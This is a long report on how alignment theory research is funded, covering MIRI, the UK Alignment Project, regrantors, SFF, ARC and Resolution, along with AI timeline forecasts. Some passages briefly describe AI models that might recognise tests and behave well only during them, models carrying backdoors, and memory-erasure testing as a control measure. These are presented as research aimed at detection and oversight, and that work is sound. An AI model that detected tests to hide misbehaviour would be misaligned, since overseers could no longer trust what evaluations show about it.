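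General support kept MIRI's agent foundations research going for years after a mostly negative review, but it also left the researchers dependent on its leaders' beliefs. As with OpenAI's Superalignment team, a change of strategy ended their jobs, even though MIRI was a nonprofit with no products and no shortage of money.

Funders could have protected the researchers better by attaching some of the money to them. A five-year grant to the team, for example, could have paid MIRI for as long as MIRI was willing to host the team, and moved with the team when they left. This would have left MIRI less free to respond to new evidence, so it makes sense only for a funder with its own reasons to believe in the team. Such a funder could also promise a year or two of salary after a split, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does for investigators it drops. Paying five people $200,000 each would cost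 $1 million a year, about a seventh of what MIRI spent in 2020.

The team's position at Resolution is similar in that Gillen expects to disagree with the rest of the organisation about priorities from time to time. He had worried that Resolution's interest in automating research might speed up AI progress, and says that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything it does. If Coefficient Giving wants the team to outlast such disagreements, it could agree with Resolution now on how much notice and money the researchers would get if they had to leave.

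## Open calls and small grants for alignment theory

Researchers who leave an institute, as MIRI's agent foundations team did in 2024, usually have to live on grants. They can propose a project to an open call or ask one of a few small funders to cover their living expenses for about a year. The largest open call so far came from the British government.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and three others joined later, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million). By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's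 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which it says had no influence on the selection and only let the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. At the average award of about £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. Reviewers evidently found more good projects than the first donors could fund.

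More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60, which is about 7% of all applicants but 59% of those invited. Most applicants were therefore rejected at the first stage, where they had 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* left one week between the deadline and the shortlist. At full length, 800 forms come to nearly a million words. Reviewers working at that speed can recognise a familiar problem or a well-known professor, but they will probably struggle to assess a new definition.

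Shortlisted applicants then had about a month to improve their proposals with help from a UK AISI researcher. A separate panel judged the revised proposals, so that these researchers couldn't argue for the ones they had worked on.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application had to pass all five of the reviewers' criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's ability to deliver. Feasibility required defined methods and expected outcomes, and actionability required "clear, tangible outputs". These are hard to promise when the research aims to find the right question. If a good proposal had a 90% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of passing all five. If its chances on feasibility and actionability were only 50% each, its overall chance would drop to 18%.

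Some theory still received funding. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to apply mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the result the designer wants, such as auction rules under which nobody gains by bidding less than they are willing to pay. Part of the project concerns memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget, unlike an employee. For example, a developer could present a system with the same tempting choice 100 times, erase its memory each time, and make only one of the choices real. If the system misbehaved once, there would be a 99% chance that it did so in a test. By September 2026, Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh had released *Mechanism design for alignment and control*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper on debate theory with funding from the Australian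 government, already cites it.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won a grant to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. With today's optimisers, nobody can predict well which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, have designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will test it on larger networks and study whether developers could use this predictability to steer training away from misaligned solutions. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a third project, Ben Van Roy's attempt to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

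All of these researchers have university posts. The open call drew some of their attention to alignment and brought new methods into the field, which is probably what such calls do best. A short grant also does them little harm, because their salaries continue when it ends.

Another award went to LawZero, a nonprofit whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the project's advisory board, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI had a process for conflicts of interest, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the award is not evidence of favouritism. But it is another example of people in a small field advising funders whose money they also need.

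### The terms of the grants

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but only 4 to 6 months for those it funded itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* assumes the shorter period throughout. Some awards were longer. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, for example, received two years of British government funding for five full-time researchers, who are studying whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. Even two years is short for theory, given that debate researchers took five years to get from describing the obfuscated arguments problem to partially solving it.

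UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher has reported on milestones. If a project can't be completed, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless the researcher has a valid reason. These terms resemble the contract that pushes researchers towards the known method in Manso's model, but they are more lenient than they appear, because a paper counts as a deliverable and could report a dead end. Grantees also typically have a monthly call with a specialist, which gives them the prompt feedback researchers need when they try new methods.

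The grant agreement ends if the researcher moves to another university. Funding that moved with researchers would have protected MIRI's team when the institute changed direction.

### What happened to the second round

In February 2026 the British government announced that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. By August, according to a notice on the project's website, applications were closed and UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

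By then, much of the team behind the project had left. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would remain an adviser. He and two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution, which may later make its own grants, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Other team members followed them. Their departure could explain the missing round, since the project had relied on UK AISI's researchers to read proposals and advise grantees. But the first round had also used up the £27 million, so another would have needed new money.

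More than 700 applicants did not receive grants. UK AISI had told them they could revise their proposals for a later round, but it gave individual feedback only to those on the shortlist. The successful applicants' grants, which began in early 2026 and last 6 to 24 months, will run out between late summer 2026 and early 2028, and nobody has announced a follow-up call. One large call can show that hundreds of researchers are willing to work on alignment, but few will build a career in it unless they expect another call.

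### Regrantors and the Long-Term Future Fund

Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers are part-time, and several usually also work in AI safety. At a typical stipend of about $100,000 a year, $1 million pays for ten years of one person's work. The fund can support people who need less than a large foundation's smallest grant, or whose ideas are too odd for one.

Manifund, a charity that runs an online grants platform, gives experts their own budgets to distribute, a practice called regranting. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2 million, averaging about $14,000 each.

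Little of this went to theory. One regrantor, Thomas Larsen, gave $40,000 to a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", enough to fund about five months of work at $100,000 a year. Three regrantors gave a total of $80,000 to research on acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate still take each other's reasoning into account. PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, received $25,000. The three together received about 7% of the cycle's total, and each received less than the $100,000 that went to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI.

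Regranting is quick because one person can decide. Before backing the acausal research, Larsen asked several people he trusted about the team, and all of them recommended it. A committee would have taken longer and might have rejected the project. But regranting depends on whom the regrantor knows, and regrantors don't have to read proposals from strangers.

Regrantors can also find theory hard to judge. In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, explained an earlier $25,000 grant in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought large funders had turned towards applied work and somebody should support more speculative research. But he said he didn't really know how to evaluate such research and preferred to leave that to PIBBSS.

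### Combining several people's judgments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method called the "S-Process". Each recommender estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional sum of money. The donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, decides how much to defer to each recommender, and software simulates many ways of dividing the budget among the recommenders. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the process is generally meant to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than those that excite every recommender.

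Suppose three recommenders each control $100,000, and they score a theory group 9, 3 and 3, and a monitoring project 6, 6 and 6. As in the ARPA-E example, a funder that ranked by average score would put the monitoring project first. If each recommender instead gives their own share to their favourite, the theory group gets $100,000 and the monitoring project gets $200,000. The Alignment Project, by contrast, can reject a proposal for failing a single criterion, even if somebody loves it.

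Actual results can be even more lopsided. In 2025 the fund divided its 12 recommenders into a main group of six and two specialised groups of three. One group of three recommended $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 due to PIBBSS, and the main group recommended the other $12,000. If three other people had been in that specialised group, PIBBSS might have received almost nothing. To collect $994,000 of the total, PIBBSS also had to raise the same amount from other donors by the end of June 2026.

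The 2025 round recommended $34.3 million in total. About $1.7 million of that, or 5%, went to six recipients in or close to agent foundations:

| Recipient | Amount | Years of one researcher at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | 5.9 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | 2.6 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $244,000 | 2.4 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | 2.3 |
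| James Payor | $202,000 | 2.0 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | 1.4 |

The fund sets no end dates for these grants, so the last column is only a guide to how long they might last. A group with two researchers would use up $140,000 in about eight months, but a frugal theorist could make a grant last for years. Each grant is general support for the recipient's research, and none of the six depended on matching donations.

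The fund can also pay before a round ends. It sent out over $6 million of the 2025 money early as "speculation grants", including $200,000 to Wentworth. If the final recommendation is lower than the speculation grant, the recipient keeps the full speculation grant. For example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received a speculation grant of $235,000 and a final recommendation of $85,000.

### How short grants affect the choice of problem

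Suppose a theorist on one-year grants can choose between two three-year problems. The first will produce something publishable every year, which gives a 90% chance of renewal each time. The second will produce nothing until the end, which lowers the chance to 70%. The theorist's chance of still being funded in the third year is 81% on the first problem and 49% on the second. If both problems would succeed equally often with secure funding, the second has to be about 65% more valuable to be worth choosing.

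Short-term funding also affects who becomes a theorist. Kidd thinks that the field especially needs people who can connect theory with experiments and that they take years to develop. He estimated that the ideal training programme for them would last 12 to 24 months. His own programme lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension.

It is hard to tell how often money changes what theorists do. Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving from speculative research towards mainstream interpretability, which he thought might make it easier to fund but would be a mistake. Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS before she joined ARIA, gave a scientific reason for the change. She had not been entirely happy with its research in the first two years, and had seen many promising theories come to nothing because the theorists had no contact with real systems and so could not tell whether they were making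 progress.

Another reader, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, answered that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not gained from the industry around them. Shannon's career gives both views some support, since he worked among telephone engineers but it took decades for anyone to build codes that came close to his limit. A theorist may need regular contact with real systems and still have no result to show a funder after a year.

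### How long the money lasts

The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange and its founders, opened in February 2022 and within months had promised more than $100 million to causes including AI safety. In November the exchange went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and the bankrupt company's lawyers later tried to recover money the fund had already paid out. A grantee would have been better off with one year of funding paid upfront by a safer donor than with a three-year promise from the Future Fund.

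Today's small funders also depend on a few people. Tallinn alone financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The fund had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million but recommended $34 million, which helped applicants, though nobody could have planned around it. The Long-Term Future Fund relies on donations, and in early 2022 people seriously discussed closing it and handing its work to another organisation. It survived, and most of the proposed replacements never appeared.

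New funding may depend heavily on AI companies. Alexander Berger projects $40 billion a year in new American giving, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but this is a modelled estimate and nobody has committed the money. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune. Some existing donors are in a similar position, since Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic.

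This is a particular problem for theory. AI shares will probably do well if progress is fast and badly if it is slow, but slow progress would give theorists more time to finish something useful. Suppose a donor's AI shares are worth $100 million today and are equally likely to rise to $180 million in a fast world or fall to $20 million in a slow one, and that a dollar spent on theory does one unit of good in the fast world and three in the slow one. If the donor keeps the shares, the expected good is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 20 × 3, or 120 million units. If the donor sells them now and keeps the cash, it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 × 3, or 200 million.

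Work on present models may be most urgent when progress is fast, which can be a reason to hold AI shares to fund it. A donor who also supports theory could reasonably keep some AI shares for that work and safer assets for theory. Government money is less exposed to share prices, but the Alignment Project's missing second round shows that it can be just as unreliable.

### What longer commitments would change

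An endowment would protect a theory group from most of these problems. A group that spent 4% of its capital each year would need $25 million to spend $1 million a year indefinitely. It would need only about $8 million to spend the same amount for ten years and then close, if its investments earned 4% a year above inflation. On the same assumptions, about $14 million would give the six recipients in the table their 2025 income every year for a decade. That is less than half of what the Alignment Project awarded in a single round.

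A group with ten years of funding could work on a problem that might yield no results for the first five. It could also recruit people with secure jobs elsewhere, and publish a result that embarrassed an AI company without worrying that its donors owned shares in that company. But the funder would lose the power to end the grant early. Neither a grantmaker nor a regrantor can be confident of picking the right theorists, and an endowed group that had run out of ideas could keep good people busy for years. Ten-year funding therefore makes more sense for researchers the funder already knows well than for the winners of a first open call.

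A rolling grant is a cheaper compromise. The funder starts with three years of money and adds another year after each good annual review. A researcher who fails a review still has two years to finish the work or find another job, so one bad year is much less frightening than on an annual grant. Over time, the funder spends no more on the researchers it keeps than it would with annual grants, but it pays for two extra years whenever it drops someone. To protect researchers if the donor becomes unable to pay, the funder should hand over all three years' money at the start, preferably to an independent charity that can pay the researcher wherever they work.

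## Two institutes for alignment theory: the Alignment Research Center and Resolution

Even with ten years of funding, a theory group needs a workplace and colleagues. Two nonprofits with offices in Berkeley, California, provide both, on very different scales. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021, is a small group with one agenda. Resolution, founded in June 2026, has a $160 million grant and several agendas, and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

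### ARC's search for the right question

Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and is now its executive director. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* calls it a small research group and names four other researchers who supervise newcomers there. Six people wrote its main paper of 2026. ARC once housed the team that became METR, a separate organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million grant to ARC in 2022 was less than a hundredth the size of Resolution's grant.

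ARC began with a problem it called "eliciting latent knowledge". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's essay, illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though something inside it reflects the burglary. ARC wanted a way to extract that information. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

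ARC restated its problem several times over the next few years. At one stage it described its research as an attempt to combine reverse-engineering neural networks with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. It also studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Later, it took up a question from the mathematician Timothy Gowers about why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements.

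By November 2025, when it published *Competing with sampling*, ARC had a question it could test on a computer: can someone calculate a neural network's average behaviour from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation? ARC conjectures that the answer is always yes, and calls this the "matching sampling principle". One ARC researcher described the progress in 2025 as the fastest they had seen since starting there as an intern in 2022.

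ARC took about four years to find this question. A funder who reviewed ARC after two years would have seen it keep changing its question, and might not have been able to distinguish it from an institute that was making no progress.

### Predicting a network without running it

A single unit of a neural network shows how such a calculation can work. The unit adds up its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the totals follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average by running the unit on random inputs would require about 21,000 of them to bring the typical error down to 1%.

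A whole network is harder because each layer of units feeds the next, and the outputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates a summary of each layer's outputs from the summary of the layer before. The summary contains each unit's average output and how the units vary together. For more accuracy, it also includes higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. The last layer's summary gives the network's average output.

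ARC calls such methods "mechanistic". Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, says nobody there has a clear definition of the word, but he offers the rule that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. One of his examples is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 that do, sampling would put the share among all the numbers at 52%. A mechanistic estimate still assumes an even split among the unchecked numbers, so it rises above 50% by only about two millionths of a percentage point. If that assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason, which someone could find and add to the estimator.

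This caution matters for alignment because a very capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Rare failures can also escape testing without deception. A model that fails disastrously on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. An estimate based on the model's structure might reveal the danger before anyone sees a failure.

### The 2026 paper and the public contest

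Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that ARC's method can beat sampling on a simple kind of network with random weights. For a network of fixed depth and large width n, it reaches the same accuracy with roughly 1/n of the computation when the target error is small enough. For example, with a width of 1,000 and a typical error of 0.001, sampling needs a million runs of about a million multiplications per layer, or 10¹² in all. ARC's method needs about 10⁹, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

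In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the estimated event became rarer, and rare events matter most for safety. The basic technique appeared in an appendix to a 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and turning it into this result took another four years.

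In May 2026, ARC opened the problem to the public through a contest on the platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote algorithms to estimate a random network's average outputs from its weights within a fixed computing budget. The two main phases offered $150,000 in prizes. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

In the contest's first phase, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error grows with a power of the ratio of depth to width. That ratio was 1/64 in the experiments with four hidden layers, but 1/8 in the first phase, which used 32 layers and a width of 256. If the conjecture is right, the squared error of the version that tracks third-order cumulants could be about 500 times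 larger in the first phase than in those experiments. To give methods like ARC's a better chance, the organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers and a width of 1,024, which brought the ratio back to 1/64.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods with help from a language model. One team cut the error of a method like ARC's by 77% on the deepest layer, but carefully spaced sample inputs still did about eight times better. Knowledge of the network's structure was still useful, because the team reduced the error of sampling by 18% when it corrected its samples with a mechanistic estimate of the early layers.

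Sampling's win in the first phase is mild evidence against ARC's approach. Under the matching sampling principle, a good enough mechanistic method exists for networks of any depth, and failing to find one in a few weeks can't refute that. But ARC changed the networks to suit its own methods for the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, so another win for sampling would be stronger evidence.

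The contest was possible only because ARC had spent years turning a philosophical problem, how to get a model to reveal the burglary, into one where solutions could be scored. Scoring also gives people a reason to look for loopholes, and for the second phase AIcrowd banned any computation that its software could not count.

### What ARC's plan still needs

ARC hopes to watch a network during training, record the structure that training adds, and use it to estimate how often the finished model would do something catastrophic. Developers could then train the model to bring that estimate down. Winer describes how far each part has got:

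| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimating behaviour without relying on samples | Works for some random networks, especially wide and shallow ones |
| Finding the structure that training adds and using it in the estimate | "Half-baked"; ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| Handling the inputs that real users supply | Little concrete work, though the technical questions are now clearer |
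| Defining what behaviour to train for | The most neglected part |
| Detecting good results that a model reached for the wrong reasons | Optional; nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture |

The second part is the main obstacle to practical use, because companies deploy trained networks, not random ones. ARC says that good mechanistic estimates are hard to design even for tiny trained networks. It is betting that it can solve the random case first and then adapt the method to each step of training, but it hasn't finished the first stage. Winer thinks that finding good toy examples of structure would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". A funder could ask every year whether ARC has found such examples, without demanding a usable product.

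A small institute with a clear question can also get help from outside. Winer wants different academics to work on the kinds of networks and computation they already understand. ARC also takes on newcomers through MATS. It looks for people with the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate, gives them at least an hour a week with a mentor, and may later hire them.

### Resolution's grant and structure

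Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that pioneered the use of singular learning theory in alignment. Geoffrey Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus.

Coefficient Giving's grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to others. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and said they would prepare to raise at least ten times more if the approach worked.

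The announcement gives no end date. The money is much more than most theorists ever get, but it is not an endowment and may not last as long as its size suggests. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and expects to use a lot of computing power. If it had 60 staff and spent $500,000 a year on each, including computing, the base would last about three and a half years, or less than two if it spent twice as much on each.

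The conditions on the remaining $52 million do not require an early theorem, so they don't push researchers towards easy results. But they reward growth, so a director who can't find a sixth excellent researcher may feel pressure to hire a merely good one rather than risk losing funding. Coefficient Giving could reduce that pressure by letting Resolution keep the money for later if it hires slowly.

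Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's long review of MIRI in 2016 led to a grant 320 times smaller. Resolution's founders had longer records than most applicants, which may have made a quick decision reasonable. Speed also helps people who must decide whether to leave secure jobs. But six weeks is a short time to examine a plan covering several difficult fields, so the funder probably based its decision mainly on its confidence in the founders.

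Resolution will have a handful of research directors who report to Irving, each with substantial freedom over their area's research, culture and hiring. Resolution hopes this federated structure will preserve the focus and strong opinions that make small teams work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving listed the main initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight (debate and similar methods), complexity theory, personas (sets of traits that tend to go together in a model's behaviour), agent foundations and philosophy.

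### The case for one large institute

The founders' main argument for size is that partial successes in different areas can complete one another. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might supply that aim, but it would be useless if practical training could never reach the safe outcome its theory describes. Learning theory and game theory could help determine whether training will reach it.

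Suppose that each of two research areas has a 10% chance of solving a problem alone and a 30% chance of solving half of it. If researchers never combine work from the two areas, there is a 19% chance that the problem is solved. If they do, and two half-solutions always fit together, the chance rises to 28%. In practice many halves won't fit, so the real gain would be smaller.

Researchers don't need the same employer to exchange ideas. For example, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of its 2026 paper, thanks Irving for his comments. The founders reply that separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If they do so every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get only six rounds, while people in the same building can talk every day. This argument is much weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence to take 20 years.

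A simpler reason for a large institute is that it can spread fixed costs over more researchers. AI companies may refuse to give outside researchers access to their strongest models unless those researchers have good security. If adequate security cost $3 million a year, it would take a tenth of a $30 million budget, but the entire budget of a ten-person institute that spent $300,000 per researcher. The founders also plan to invest heavily in research automation, which needs engineers and computing power that a small group would struggle to afford.

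A large institute is also easier for donors to fund. At $300,000 per person per year, the base grant could instead have paid for nine ten-person institutes for four years, but Coefficient Giving would have had to find and assess nine founding teams, and experienced founders are scarce. The easier funding matters when so few grantmakers handle so much money, but it isn't evidence of which arrangement would produce better research.

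### Why Resolution stayed outside the AI companies

The founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models and a better view of how the company trains them. They stayed outside for two reasons. First, their research may find only obstacles, and they want to be free to say so loudly. Second, they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current models tends to draw people away from other research.

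Irving told 80,000 Hours that decades of machine learning had taught the companies that experiments work, so they find it hard to take other approaches. He thinks they do hardly any theory, even though they now say they want to. This is somewhat overstated, since Google DeepMind has kept some theoretical research. But it fits what happened at OpenAI, and Resolution's theorists are less likely than company theorists to lose their computing power to a product launch.

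Resolution is independent of the AI companies but not of its donors. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Resolution wants to raise money from several sources later, and its announcement mentions the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned share sale as possible sources of new money for AI safety. If Resolution came to rely on that money, a finding that alignment is harder than the companies think could reduce the wealth that funds its work.

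### What a large institute costs the field

Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people who could otherwise found new groups. At 40 to 80 staff, it could employ as many people as the Shallow Review counted in most lines of alignment theory in 2025. Some of its employees will be engineers and operations staff, and Resolution may attract people from other fields. Still, if it hires five people who would each have started an institute, the field loses five independent judgments about what to work on.

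Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. That makes sense for an organisation that wants to move quickly, but it leaves the training to others, including ARC, which has far fewer people to do it. The founders recognise the problem and suggest that the field create posts for younger researchers with their own ideas. Coefficient Giving could pay for such posts at universities or smaller institutes, so that people who now supervise beginners don't leave a gap when they join Resolution.

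Resolution's founders say they will support smaller organisations and may give them grants. This could help groups that large funders overlook. But a small institute might then depend on Resolution's money while Resolution was trying to hire its best researchers, and it would have good reason to avoid criticising Resolution's work. For these reasons, grants to possible rivals should come from another funder.

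Putting many agendas under one leadership carries a further risk, most obviously that a single collapse would end them all, but this reduces the chance of a success only slightly. Suppose there are six areas, each with a 10% chance of an important success if its institute survives, and each institute has a 20% chance of collapsing first. Six separate institutes have a 39% chance of at least one success. One institute covering all six areas has a 37% chance, so even a small benefit from working together would make up the difference.

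The choice of areas matters much more. If the single institute's leaders dropped three of the six areas, its chance of at least one success would fall to 22%. A federation therefore protects the portfolio only if directors can keep working on ideas that the chief scientist doubts. Freedom to hire helps, but a director also needs a secure budget.

Irving has given reasons not to concentrate on one area even if time looks short. Extra spending on the same area usually brings diminishing returns. People may also disagree until the very end about how much time is left, so nobody will know when to make a final bet. And he wants researchers to know that they won't suddenly lose their jobs because priorities have changed, as happened to MIRI's agent foundations team.

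### What the two records show so far

ARC, a small group, has produced a theorem, a working method and a public test of that method. These are real results, but they concern random networks and have not changed how companies train frontier models. Years of reformulating the problem led ARC to a clear question, but one case can't show how often patient funding would lead to such a result.

Resolution has raised money and recruited people quickly, including the new agent foundations team. But it is only about six months old, and its founders' earlier achievements were at other institutions. Growing to 80 staff would show that it can hire. A result that needed two of its research areas, and that neither group would have reached alone, would be better evidence for the founders' case.

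Resolution's size is a reason for the next donor to fund a different institute. Another $3 million a year would add about a tenth to Resolution's $30 million budget, but it could pay for an entire ten-person institute. If that institute had its own leaders and a different idea of what matters, it would add more variety to the field than a seventh research area at Resolution. ARC is an obvious candidate for growth, since it already has a defined problem and a way to train people to work on it.

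## Whether long programmes make sense if advanced AI comes soon

ARC took about four years to find its research question and is still working on the first stage of its plan. Such slow research looks pointless if very capable AI arrives in three years. Open Philanthropy's advisors raised a similar objection in 2016, doubting that agent foundations would help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

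To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose very capable AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a programme is useful only if it finishes first. With a 10% yearly chance, a ten-year programme finishes in time with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and a four-year programme with probability 0.66. With a 25% yearly chance, these probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.32. The last column of the table shows how many times more valuable the ten-year programme's result would have to be to make up for the delay.

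| Yearly chance of arrival | Four-year programme finishes in time | Ten-year programme finishes in time | Extra value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 5.6 times |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.001 | 64 times |

### Forecasts in late 2026

Serious forecasters have made predictions near both ends of this table. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing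 about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

The LEAP panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 3%. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. This is, if anything, easier to achieve than automating all white-collar work, so the definitions don't explain the gap. Timing may explain some of it, because the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before OpenAI announced on 20 May what Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

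Forecasts have also changed quickly. In a 2023 survey described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Lifland's group changed its view within three months. Its August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied for November. Forecasters revise their dates too often for a funder to sensibly plan a whole field around one date.

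### The chance of having more time

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) proposes weighing each possible arrival date by its probability and by how much good the money would do if AI arrived then. A funder who thinks AI will probably come soon may still do more good by funding work that is useful only if AI comes late, particularly if most other funders are preparing for an early arrival.

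Uncertainty about the yearly chance that advanced AI arrives also raises the probability that a long programme finishes in time. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 40% or 2%. A ten-year programme then finishes before advanced AI arrives with probability 0.41, almost entirely because of the 2% case. Using the average yearly chance, 21%, would give 0.09.

Governments could deliberately delay advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the November forecast, recommends a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay would be much less useful if nobody had kept long-term alignment research going.

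The chance that advanced AI is still far off justifies keeping some slow programmes running now, though it doesn't show that they should get most of the budget. The funder could instead invest the money and start the slow work once it is clear that there is time, which would be reasonable for work that more money can speed up. But a ten-year programme that starts in 2030 won't finish until 2040, and theorists who left the field in the meantime may not return.

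### Partial results and early warnings

A long programme loses less to the early arrival of advanced AI if it produces something useful along the way. Suppose a ten-year programme delivers a third of its value after three years and the rest at the end. If advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, the early results raise the programme's expected value from 6% of the full amount to 18%. Resolution expects some deep ideas from agent foundations, and from research like ARC's, to be useful when added to existing language-model methods, though there are few examples so far. Funders should welcome partial results but not insist on them, for the reasons in Manso's model.

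Research sometimes finds obstacles sooner than solutions. In debate theory, researchers identified the obfuscated arguments problem after two years and found a partial solution after seven. If advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, a result that takes two years has a 56% chance of coming in time, and one that takes seven years has a 13% chance.

A proof that an alignment method fails could help a government or company decide whether to slow down. However, another method might still work, and a company in a race can reply that the proof's assumptions don't apply to its models. The proof would be most persuasive if it concerned a method that companies already relied on and if they could reproduce the failure in a real model.

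### Leaving the work for AI to finish

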